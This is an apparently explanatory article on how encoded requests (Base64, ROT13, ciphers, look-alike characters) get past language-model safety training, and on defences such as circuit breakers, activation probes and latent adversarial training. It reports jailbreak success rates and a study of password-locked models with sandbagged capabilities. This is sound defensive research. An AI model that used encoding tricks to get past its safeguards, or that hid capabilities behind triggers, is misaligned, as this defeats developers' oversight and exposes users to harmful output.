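# Representation-level safety defences and encoded text

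## Encoded requests and the case for defending activations

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for working malware. This training relies mostly on ordinary written language, and some models that refuse a request in plain English will answer the same request when it is encoded. An encoding reversibly changes how a text is written but keeps its meaning. Examples include Base64, letter ciphers and look-alike characters from another alphabet.

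A developer can decode incoming text before the model processes it, or add encoded examples to the safety training, but both remedies work best on encodings that somebody thought of in advance. Since 2024 researchers have also built representation-level defences, which act on the numbers a model computes internally. They hope that harmful requests produce similar numbers however they are encoded. A defence trained on plain English would then also work on a held-out encoding, meaning one absent from its training data. A defence is invariant to encoding if it acts the same way on a request whether the request is plain or encoded.

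### One sentence in four forms

Dyalog's *base64*, a documentation page for a programming library, gives the harmless example "If I were only dafter" with its Base64 form. Here is the sentence in Base64 and two other encodings.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | If I were only dafter |
| ROT13 | Vs V jrer bayl qnsgre |
| Base64 | SWYgSSB3ZXJlIG9ubHkgZGFmdGVy |
| Look-alike characters | If I wеrе оnlу dаftеr |

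ROT13 moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so word lengths and spaces stay the same and applying it again restores the original. Base64 splits every three bytes into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 printable characters. "If " with its space becomes SWYg, and "ere" becomes ZXJl. Word boundaries disappear, and the same letter can be encoded differently depending on its position in the three bytes. In the last row, Cyrillic letters replace a, e, o and y, so a computer receives different characters even though a human reader sees almost no change.

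The model works on tokens, which a tokeniser produces by cutting the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. In ordinary English, these pieces are often whole words. ROT13 and Base64 produce fragments that rarely line up with words, and a Cyrillic letter in the middle of "were" breaks up a word that would otherwise be a single token. Zhang, Feng and colleagues noted in *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) that some encodings lengthen the token sequence without adding any characters. The meaning is still recoverable in every row of the table, but the model has to recover it from different tokens.

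### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes tokens through a series of layers, 32 in a typical model with eight billion parameters. Each layer computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each token, and this vector is the token's activation at that layer. An activation also depends on earlier tokens, so the activation of a request's last token can carry information about the whole request.

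Researchers look for directions in this space. Subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, and the result is a simple estimate of a harmfulness direction, along which the two kinds of request separate. A refusal direction controls behaviour: strengthening or removing it changes whether the model refuses. To compare two vectors $a$ and $b$, researchers use cosine similarity,

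$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths. Representation rerouting, the main circuit-breaker method, pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards a cosine of 0 with their original values.

A linear probe is a simple classifier on activations. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and treats a high total as a sign of, say, harmful intent. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, where 50% is guessing. A probe can score above 50% by detecting something other than harm. In the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, harmful requests averaged 86.0 characters and harmless ones 73.8, and sorting by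 length alone gave an AUROC of 65.4%. Every encoding they tried preserved that difference, so a probe could seem to recognise harm in ciphered text while responding only to length.

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. Authors use different denominators. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, counts attempts, so a request tried in six disguises counts six times. If one of the six attempts succeeded, the ASR for that request would be 17%, while counting by request would give 100%.

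### The explanation from 2023

Researchers began studying encoded requests in mid-2023. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 through a chat interface, without access to weights or training data. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work, disguised them in various ways, and labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear.

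*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that safety training does not cover. Base64 is the paper's clearest example. Web pages contain plenty of it, and a 2024 blog post, *LLMs Understand Base64*, suggests that models learn to decode it because this helps them predict the text of those pages. Safety training probably included few or no harmful requests in Base64, so the model got little or no practice in refusing them.

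The results fit this account. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% of the plain requests, and to 34% when both request and answer were in Base64. These rates represent only one and eleven requests, so they are imprecise, but the increase is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of the Base64 requests because it could not follow the text, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 had the same trouble with ROT13, where 62% of its replies were unclear. Wei and colleagues warned that larger models would keep opening new gaps of this kind.

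Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, found the same pattern a month later with both requests and replies in cipher. They first checked whether the models could converse in cipher. With a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a few places, human raters judged 94% of GPT-4's replies natural and relevant, and none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. On English requests about crime, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 73.4% of the time in the Caesar cipher, compared with 0% in plain text without the surrounding prompt. With letters written as ASCII codes, which both models could partly manage, the unsafe rates were 68.3% for GPT-4 and 37.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

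The cipher does not explain all of these unsafe replies. The prompts around the ciphered requests were themselves adversarial, and a version in ordinary English drew unsafe replies from GPT-4 70.9% of the time. The comparison between the two models is better evidence than the absolute rates, because the model that was better at using the cipher also behaved unsafely more often when using it.

Mismatched generalisation is still used as an explanation; *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds its experiments on it. But Wei and colleagues could confirm it only indirectly, from outside the models, and it covers two different internal situations. The model may never represent an encoded request as harmful, or it may do so without that representation triggering a refusal.

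*Jailbroken* also supplies what is probably the best argument for defending activations. It calls for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A separate filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request in Base64. A defence on the model's own activations is better placed, because the model computes its answer from them, so they must contain whatever it has worked out about the request. This point about activations goes beyond what Wei and colleagues claimed. It also establishes only that the information exists, and a defence may still fail to find it.

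### How well current models read and refuse

By late 2026 the simple disguises of 2023 rarely worked on the strongest models. Franco sent 46,956 disguised harmful requests to each of two Anthropic models through their public interface, and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models judged the answer harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.17% for Opus 4.8 and 0.04% for Fable 5. These figures pool Base64 and character ciphers with role-play and other fixed templates, so neither is a rate for encodings alone. They also don't show why the attempts failed, because a model that recognised the harm would score the same as one that refused anything in Base64.

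Maddula (2026) made a finer measurement on small open models in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*. Maddula gave 300 harmful requests in seven forms to five models with three to nine billion parameters. An automated judge sorted the replies into harmful answers, safe responses, failures to understand, and a small indeterminate remainder. Maddula checked this judge against a second judge and a human annotator.

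| Form of the request | Harmful answer | Safe response | Failure to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike characters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits for letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

Of the 343 replies that were harmful in plain text, 299 became failures to understand in Base64 and only 34 became safe responses. Counting only harmful answers would therefore make Base64 appear to make these models far safer. Mistral 7B sometimes wrote that it had decoded the request and then answered a different one, such as by giving a tomato sauce recipe in reply to a request about attacking a database. It also raises the plain-text average substantially, because it answered 91% of the harmful requests in plain text. Without it, the average falls from 22.9% to about 6%.

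Even the safe responses in the Base64 row are ambiguous, because Maddula counted a short refusal as safe whether or not the model had decoded the request. The study included no benign requests for comparison. All the altered forms also included emojis or an added question frame, so the rows do not show the effect of encoding alone. The judge labelled encoded replies as failures to understand more often than the human annotator did.

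Tests on harmless text show that models vary widely in their ability to read encoded text. *Base64Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, asked models to convert 1,700 strings into and out of Base64 with no tools and no written reasoning (GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting). Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted 75.9% perfectly and GPT-5 65.8%, while models of around eight billion parameters could barely do the task. Those models are a year old, and the strings included long random sequences, which are harder to convert than English sentences. The benchmark left out three stronger Claude models because they refused the task or set off output filters too often, even though the strings were harmless. Some of the strings did imitate passwords and keys.

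### Three conditions

The idea behind a representation-level defence for encoded text is really a claim about three things, all of which must hold:

1. The model decodes the text.
2. The model represents the decoded harm as it represents the same harm in plain text.
3. The defence acts on that representation at the layer and token where it appears.

Models often cannot decode encoded requests. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the open models tested could decode ROT13, and Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64 either. Zhang and colleagues tried 19 encodings and found that Llama-3.1-8B could decode 7 of them and Mistral-7B could decode 5. A model that cannot decode a request cannot knowingly comply with it, so its failure to comply is not evidence that a defence works. Refusal does not show that a model has decoded the request,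 either. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) included two encodings that none of its four models could decode, and the models refused nearly every prompt in them, harmful or benign. The harm gap corrects for this by subtracting the refusal rate on matched benign requests from the rate on harmful ones. Stronger models can decode more. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.5 decodes ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 cannot. Testing a defence on an eight-billion-parameter model therefore covers mostly encodings that pose little danger to that model, and provides the least evidence about the stronger models, for which the question matters.

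Even if the model decodes the request, its internal state may differ from the one produced by the same request in plain text. It may contain enough information to produce an answer but have a weaker component along the harmfulness direction. To test for this, researchers fit a probe on plain text and apply it unchanged to encoded text. Fitting a new probe on the encoded examples would provide weaker evidence, because it could rely on any feature that happens to differ between the harmful and harmless sets.

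Zhang and colleagues ran this transfer test on two content guards, separate models that label a prompt safe or unsafe before a chat model answers it. On Llama Guard 3, with different requests for fitting and testing, the probe reached an AUROC of 93.5% on plain text and 84.5% on look-alike characters. The representation therefore survived the change of characters, though the probe detected it less reliably. When the same requests were used for fitting and testing, the AUROC on look-alike characters was 98.5%, because the probe was partly recognising individual prompts. The probe gave no trustworthy signal on genuine ciphers, and Zhang and colleagues recorded those cases as unmeasured. When a probe finds nothing at one layer and one token, the content may still be elsewhere, or in a form that no linear probe can detect.

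Finally, the defence must act where the decoded meaning appears, and strongly enough to change the output. Decoding takes computation, so the meaning of a Base64 request might emerge several layers later than that of a plain one, or only at the final token. A defence at a fixed layer could then act too early. It could also act in the right place but too weakly. Zhang and colleagues found a likely example using requests with invisible characters between the letters. For roughly 8% of harmful prompts on Llama Guard 3 and 7% on WildGuard, the probe detected the harmful content but the guard still returned "safe". This evidence is correlational, since they did not alter the activations to see whether the verdict changed, and it comes from guards, which may differ from chat models.

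This distinction matters because, although more training on when to refuse might correct a model's failure to act on harm it already represents, it can do little if the model does not represent the harm.

### Encoded input, encoded output, and where decoding happens

A user can encode the request, ask for an encoded answer, or do both, and a model may respond differently to each. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 9% of requests when only the input was in Base64, 6% when only the output was, and 34% when both were. For Claude v1.3 the figures were 0%, 3% and 38%. They judged encoding the input to be more important than encoding the output, but they tested only 32 requests, so the two conditions differ by a single request in GPT-4 and by one in the opposite direction in Claude. The large effect of encoding both is much clearer.

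Encoding both the request and the answer is plausibly harder to defend against than encoding only one. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the answer is in plain English, harmful words soon pass through the layers in plain form, so a defence that acts during generation has familiar text to work on, even when the request was in cipher. If only the answer is encoded, ordinary refusal training can act on the plain request before the first token is written. Encoding both removes both opportunities, so a defence that stops plain answers to Base64 requests may not stop encoded answers to them.

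Writing encoded text is a separate ability from reading it. Most models in *Base64Bench* decoded better than they encoded. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) could not get Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 or two Qwen3 models to reason in legible ROT13 even about the capital of Hawaii, though Claude 3.5 Haiku managed it. A low ASR with encoded answers may therefore reflect poor encoding. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) separately measures how readily a model decrypts harmful instructions and harmful responses, comparing each with benign text.

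It matters just as much whether the model decodes the text within its layers or writes out the plain text before it answers. Yuan and colleagues noticed in preliminary trials that models given bare ciphered text tended to translate it. *LLMs Understand Base64* suggests that models answer Base64 directly by default, just as they answer a French question without first translating it into English. Both may happen, depending on the model and the prompt. If the model writes the translation into its reply or reasoning, the harmful request is present as ordinary tokens, and a defence that responds to them shows only that it works on plain text. If the model decodes the text internally, there are no such tokens, and the defence depends entirely on how the layers represent the encoded text.

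A correct written translation does not prove that the model had represented the meaning of the request before it began writing. It can decode a Base64 string piece by piece, using only a few characters of the input for each piece, and the meaning of the whole may emerge only as the plain text accumulates. Asking a model to write out the plain text, the usual test of decoding ability, can therefore overstate how much meaning was available at the end of the encoded request, where a defence on the input would have to act.

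## Circuit breakers, 2024

Circuit breakers are trained changes to a language model that disrupt its activations when it starts to produce harmful content. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced them in June 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their main method, representation rerouting (RR), needs no examples of attacks, so it is an obvious candidate for defending against encodings that nobody anticipated.

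### Covering outputs instead of inputs

Zou and colleagues point out that refusal training adds a state in which the model refuses but does not remove the states that lead to a harmful answer, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them. Adversarial training, which adds known attacks to the training data, often helps little against new ones. Filters on the input and output add cost, and sophisticated attackers can get round them.

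Their alternative targets the representations behind harmful outputs. Thousands of different prompts might lead a model to write the same harmful instructions, but Zou and colleagues hold that the representation behind those instructions does not depend on the attack that elicited them. They therefore call their defence "attack-agnostic". If they are right, a defender can cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs instead of anticipating every prompt. Generation also takes many steps, so an attacker has to keep the model producing harmful text throughout the answer, while the defence can interrupt it at any token.

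This argument fits a Base64 request answered in plain English, because the defence then has familiar text to act on. It covers an answer in Base64 only if the model's activations depend on the text's meaning rather than its tokens. Zou and colleagues assume that the representation behind a harmful output is independent of the attack that elicits it. They support this assumption with test results, so how far it can be relied on depends on what they tested.

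### The training data

RR uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains text that should set off the defence. Zou and colleagues built it by having an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and harmful answers in many categories. They dropped any example that closely matched an item in HarmBench, the benchmark they later used to test the defence. The retain set contains text that the model should keep processing as before, including ordinary instructional conversations and a collection of prompts for detecting exaggerated refusal. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most plain harmful requests, so for that model Zou and colleagues added refusals to the retain set to keep rerouting from damaging this behaviour.

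Llama-3's refusals caused a second difficulty. Rerouting needs the activations a model has while complying with a harmful request, but a model that sees the request tends to refuse it. Training on the activations of a model inclined to refuse could disrupt the refusal and leave the harmful process unchanged. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the harmful requests and kept the harmful answers. The model then processes each answer as its own reply, without a request to trigger a refusal.

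They tested both choices on Llama-3, averaging the ASR over six attacks. Adding text that bypasses refusal to the circuit breaker set lowered the ASR from 5.8% to 2.5%. The score on MT-Bench, which rates general conversational ability out of ten, fell only from 8.1 to 8.0. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered the ASR further, to 0.6%, but also lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.7.

Removing requests from the examples should help with encoded input more than any other part of the method, since an example without a request can't teach the model to depend on how requests are written. It doesn't help similarly with encoded output, because the answers in the examples were ordinary text. When an example did include a request, Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to both the request and the answer.

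### The losses, with a worked example

Training runs the same text through two versions of the model, the frozen original and one with LoRA adapters (small trainable matrices added to the fixed weights) in layers 0 to 20. It then compares their activations at layers 10 and 20, roughly one third and two thirds of the way through a 32-layer model.

For a text $x_s$ from the circuit breaker set, the rerouting loss is the cosine similarity between the two activations, with negative values replaced by zero:

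$$L_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\cos(\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\,\mathrm{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

For a text $x_r$ from the retain set, the loss is the straight-line (L2) distance between them:

$$L_r=\|\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_r)-\mathrm{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\|_2.$$

Two dimensions are enough to show what the rerouting loss does, although real activations have thousands. Suppose the original model's activation on a harmful text is (3, 4), which has length 5. The table gives the loss for several activations the trained version might produce on the same text.

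| Activation after training | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (8, −6) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

If the new activation is (4, −3), its dot product with the old activation, (3, 4), is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so the two are orthogonal and the loss is at its minimum. Doubling the new activation's length to (8, −6) doesn't change the loss, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. Reversing the old activation to (−3, −4) doesn't lower the loss further, because the ReLU sets the negative cosine to zero. Without the ReLU, training would keep pushing the new activation past orthogonality towards the opposite direction.

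The total loss is $L=c_sL_s+c_rL_r$, and the two coefficients change during training. At step $t$ of $T$,

$$c_s=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right),\qquad c_r=\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral-7B, and trained for 150 steps. With $\alpha=10$, $c_s$ falls from about 9.97 at the first step ($t=1$) to 5 at the last ($t=150$), while $c_r$ rises from about 0.03 to 5. Training therefore focuses at first on disrupting harmful activations, then gives increasing weight to restoring the rest.

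For a retained text, the same move from (3, 4) to (4, −3) would be an error of $\sqrt{1^2+7^2}\approx 7.07$, the distance between the two points. Weighted by the coefficient, that error adds about 0.24 to the loss at the first step and about 35.4 at the last. A harmful text whose activation has not moved adds 9.97 at the first step and 5 at the last.

In two dimensions only one line is orthogonal to (3, 4), but in thousands of dimensions there are thousands of independent orthogonal directions, and the loss does not specify which one the activation should take. It also does not steer the model towards a polite refusal, and a model that trips its circuit breaker mid-answer often produces meaningless text. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing activations towards random targets. On Llama-3, two of the three versions failed to train, and the one that worked had an average ASR of 9.7%, compared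 with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral-7B, random targets lowered the ASR slightly more than the cosine loss did but also reduced general ability more.

The adapters have learned to shift activations on text that resembles the circuit breaker set, and the finished model has no separate detector or threshold. Zou and colleagues observed this shift by supplying the opening words of a harmful reply and comparing the two versions of Llama-3 token by token. The cosines at layers 10 and 20 fell sharply while the model was still processing the supplied words, but the cosine at layer 5 did not. The activations also often grew much larger in norm, which the loss neither encourages nor prevents.

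### Results in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the defence on HarmBench requests under ten conditions. They scored the answers with an automated classifier and checked its judgements by hand. The table shows eight of the conditions, described by the access an attacker needs. All figures are ASRs in per cent.

| Condition and access needed | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RR |
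|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| Adversarial prompts written by people: text only | 8.3 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.8 |
| Adversarial prompts written by a model (PAIR): text only | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| Translation into other languages: text only | 19.3 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 7.3 |
| Optimised text (GCG): model weights | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Prefilling: control of the start of the reply | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
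| Altered input vectors: model weights | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Altered activations: model weights | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

These results were striking for twenty minutes of training on one graphics processor, though Zou and colleagues gave no error bars. They are best taken as a record of how the defence performed against the attacks of June 2024. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) disputed the robustness claims within two months in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, and stronger attacks followed.

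The averages also combine very different kinds of access. On Llama-3, four of the ten conditions (optimised text, prefilling, altered input vectors and altered activations) account for most of the original 38.1%. Over the other six, the average started much lower, leaving less room to improve, and fell from 13.3% to 2.4%. Those six are the closer comparison for an encoded request sent through a chat window, because the sender has only text access.

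The training lowered scores on general tests only slightly. Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and Mistral-7B's fell from 7.60 to 7.53. Refusals of harmless requests rose more noticeably. Of 500 non-toxic English requests that users had sent to GPT-4, Llama-3 refused 2.2% before the training and 6.2% after it, while Mistral-7B refused 2.0% before and 3.4% after. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

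For Mistral-7B, Zou and colleagues also compared RR with R2D2, a version of the model adversarially trained against GCG. R2D2 had an average ASR of 31.7% and an MT-Bench score of 6.00, so RR was clearly better overall. R2D2 did better in two conditions, GCG (7.8% compared with 11.2% for RR) and translation (4.7% compared with 7.3%). Its training had not targeted translation, which is the condition closest to an encoding.

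The paper's strongest model was Cygnet, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods for controlling representations. Its ASR averaged 0.8%, with 7.9% for altered input vectors and 0.0% in every other condition. Its MT-Bench score of 8.21 was higher than that of the original Llama-3. Because of the other methods, Cygnet's results don't show the effect of RR alone.

### Probes trained on the same data

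If harmful answers produce recognisable activations, a developer could detect those activations and stop the model without rerouting them. Zou and colleagues also tried this. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to distinguish the activations of reply tokens in the circuit breaker set from those in the retain set. During testing, if either probe flagged any token of an answer, the system stopped generating and substituted a refusal. To make the comparison fair, they set the probes' thresholds so that the false alarm rate on harmless requests roughly matched that of RR.

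| Average ASR over five conditions | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Small neural network | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| RR | 3.1% | 11.2% |

RR had the lowest average attack success rate on both models. The neural-network probe came close on Mistral-7B and beat RR in two of the five conditions, human-written adversarial prompts (5.2% compared with 6.8%) and altered input vectors (13.0% compared with 15.7%). Even the linear probe removed about three quarters of the successful attacks. Reading activations on the answer, token by token, therefore provided much of the protection.

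The comparison probably makes the probes look better than they are, because the attackers did not know about them or optimise against them, whereas the attacks that used model weights ran directly on the rerouted model. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The comparison does not reduce the main uncertainty about encoded text, because both defences learned from the same replies in ordinary text. One practical advantage of a probe is that a researcher can read its score directly on an encoded prompt, as later work has done with ciphers.

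### Closeness to the training harms

If defenders need to cover only outputs, it matters how much of the range of harmful outputs their training data must cover. Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. The published version of the paper gives all the attack success rates, averaged over six attacks. The results for Llama-3 on four of the six test categories appear below.

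| Trained on | Tested on general harm | Tested on misinformation | Tested on cybercrime | Tested on chemical and biological harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1.9% | 15.8% | 5.6% | 20.6% |
| Misinformation | 23.1% | 0.6% | 20.3% | 41.3% |
| Cybercrime | 47.2% | 80.1% | 4.4% | 51.2% |
| Chemical and biological harm | 32.9% | 73.3% | 59.0% | 1.6% |

Across the grid, the ASR averages 2.8% when the training and test categories match and 28.6% when they differ. Broad categories transfer better than narrow ones. A model trained only on cybercrime answered 80.1% of the misinformation requests under attack. Mistral-7B generalised better, with averages of 1.3% for matching categories and 11.1% for different ones. Zou and colleagues conclude that robustness on a category largely depends on how close the training data is to that category.

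This qualifies the idea that the defence is independent of the attack. The circuit breaker can work against attacks that were not in its training data, but that data must include something like the harm requested. The grid shows that the adapters did not learn a single notion of harm that applied equally everywhere, because they responded more weakly as the text moved away from the training examples, even though all of it was in readable English. Encoding also moves text away from those examples, but the grid does not measure that effect. It varies the topic, whereas a ciphered request about malware stays on a topic that the training covered.

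### Translation, but no ciphers

None of the ten conditions used Base64, a letter cipher or any other encoding, and the closest to one was translation. The appendices give details of the attacks but don't add any encodings.

For that test, Zou and colleagues translated the HarmBench requests into six languages with Google Translate, then translated the replies back into English for scoring. On Llama-3, RR reduced the ASR to between 2.9% and 5.0% in every language. The results on Mistral-7B varied more.

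| Language | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 24.8% | 3.3% | 50.7% | 7.4% |
| Italian | 26.6% | 3.7% | 50.7% | 6.6% |
| Ukrainian | 21.1% | 3.3% | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Thai | 22.4% | 2.9% | 31.2% | 12.8% |
| Zulu | 4.6% | 2.9% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| Guarani | 16.2% | 5.0% | 14.5% | 4.1% |

These figures are evidence that the defence can still work when a request's surface form changes. A Ukrainian request shares almost no tokens with its English version, and the training data came from English-language sources, as far as the paper describes them. A breaker that had only memorised English words would probably have done worse. This is the most encouraging result in the paper for someone who expects activations to follow meaning.

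The results in Mandarin and Italian are weaker evidence about ciphers. Pretraining data contains both languages as ordinary prose that needs no decoding, so a model might represent a harmful sentence the same way in English and Italian but not in Base64.

Zulu and Guarani provide less evidence because the models know them less well, even though this might make them seem closer to a cipher. The undefended models already gave few harmful answers in Zulu, 4.6% for Llama-3 and 6.6% for Mistral-7B, possibly because they understood the requests poorly, so RR had little left to prevent. The test also lacked harmless requests in the six languages, so a defended model that answered every Thai prompt with gibberish would have scored perfectly. Zou and colleagues measured unwanted refusals only on English requests, so nobody can calculate a harm gap for the other languages.

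One small experiment in an appendix does involve disguised text. Zou and colleagues started a reply for Mistral-7B with a few words about making an illegal drug and tracked the activations. When the drug's name was written normally, the cosines changed sharply while the model was still processing those words. When the name had hyphens between its letters, the cosines fell only slightly, and the breaker took effect after the model had begun writing its own continuation. They report that a model under attack commonly starts on harmful content, then lapses into meaningless text before it reveals anything dangerous.

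This single example, with a very mild disguise, is weak evidence, but it shows that spelling alone can change when the breaker responds. The delay did little harm because the continuation was in readable English, and a ciphered answer would not have that advantage.

RR reduced the ASR of adversarial images on a model that accepts both text and images from 91.0% to 14.3%. However, Zou and colleagues had added image examples to that model's training data, so this result also does not show that a defence trained on text alone extends to another format.

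### What plain-text training leaves open

One loss pushes the new activation away from the old one on harmful texts in plain English, and the other keeps the two together on harmless texts. An encoded harmful request belongs to neither training set, so neither loss constrains its activation.

At least two kinds of solution would fit the training data equally well. The adapters may respond to a feature that the original model already computes for harmful meaning. If a decoded cipher produces the same feature, the breaker will work on it without further training. Or the adapters may respond largely to words and phrases common in the harmful answers, which a cipher would remove. Both solutions give a low loss on plain text, so a developer can't tell from the final training loss which one the model has learned. A mixture is also possible, and the drop in protection between categories of harm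 suggests that the adapters had learned at least something narrower than harm in general.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that a plain harmful text has the activation (3, 4) in the original model and the same text in cipher has the activation (5, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so the encoded version only partly keeps the plain text's direction. The adapters cannot rotate every vector by 90 degrees, because the retain loss penalises that on harmless text. They have to reroute some activations and leave others alone. Whether they reroute (5, 0) depends on the boundary they learned in training, and no training example showed which side ciphered text belongs on.

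Like any defence at fixed layers, RR may also act too early. Its adapters stop at layer 20, so they would have little harmful content to act on if the model deciphered a request only in its last ten layers.

*How Alignment Routes* (2026) illustrates the risk with ordinary refusal training. The study traced the internal signal that leads to a refusal in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, using 120 pairs of political prompts. With plain prompts, refusal tokens first appeared at layer 24 and reached 17% of the prompts in the last layers. When the same prompts were written in a letter-substitution cipher, the figure did not exceed 2% at any layer. A pilot with eight prompts found that the ciphered versions looked like harmless controls along the direction fitted on plain text. The result concerns political content, not circuit breakers, and the study notes that a relevant representation could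 exist outside the direction it measured. But it shows that a safety signal found on plain text can disappear on ciphered text, so a developer has to test a circuit breaker on encoded prompts to know how it responds to them.

### A gated capability

If an encoded request does not trigger the rerouting, the outcome depends on whether the model can still produce harmful outputs. Zou and colleagues describe circuit breakers as removing that ability rather than blocking particular attacks. An experiment from August 2026 suggests that the ability remains in the model.

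Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, trained models to answer multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt contained a password and badly otherwise. Because they knew each model had the hidden ability, they could measure how much of it a given technique recovered. They then applied RR to these password-locked models, rerouting the activations that occur without the password.

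With the password, the rerouted model's accuracy stayed within four percentage points of its original ceiling. Removing the RR adapter restored the ordinary lock. Le and colleagues conclude that rerouting leaves the capability "gated, not destroyed". The password result is the more informative of the two, because LoRA leaves the original weights untouched and removing the adapter must therefore restore the earlier model. With the adapter still in place, the password result shows that rerouting can suppress an ability on one kind of input while leaving it almost intact on another.

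The rerouted model was hard to unlock by editing its activations or fine-tuning it. On the ordinary lock, Le and colleagues recovered 99% of the lost accuracy by setting a few components of the activations to the values they have when the password is present. The same edit made the rerouted model's accuracy slightly worse. More elaborate fixed edits recovered at most 2%, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. Le and colleagues attribute this to the adapters, which act again on every pass through the model and so disrupt whatever an earlier edit has repaired.

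The result depended heavily on how Le and colleagues measured success. They tested the edit on a rerouted model that another research group had released. It seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and only 35% counted as real recovery. An evaluation that checks a single token can therefore miss most of what rerouting does.

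The experiment is limited as evidence about ordinary circuit breakers because its password was built in deliberately, and ordinary breakers have none. It also tested answers to multiple-choice questions, which differ from long harmful instructions. But an encoding held out of training could work like an accidental password. If the adapters respond to plain harmful text but not to the same text in cipher, a model that can read the cipher still has everything it needs to answer.

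## Latent adversarial training, 2024

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by attacking it during training. At each step the developer searches for a change to the input that makes the model do as badly as possible, then updates the weights so that the model does well despite the change. For an image, the change might be a slight adjustment to every pixel. Text is harder because a search can't adjust a token gradually. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as often impractical for language models because generating text attacks during training takes so much computation. Adversarial training also prepares a model mainly for the attacks the search produces.

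Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's activations instead of its input, and trains the model to behave safely despite the perturbation. Circuit breaking, by contrast, trains the model to disrupt its own activations on harmful text. If an encoding shifts the activations no further than the perturbations in training did, a model trained with LAT might refuse an encoded request without having seen the encoding before.

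### Why the attack moved inside the model

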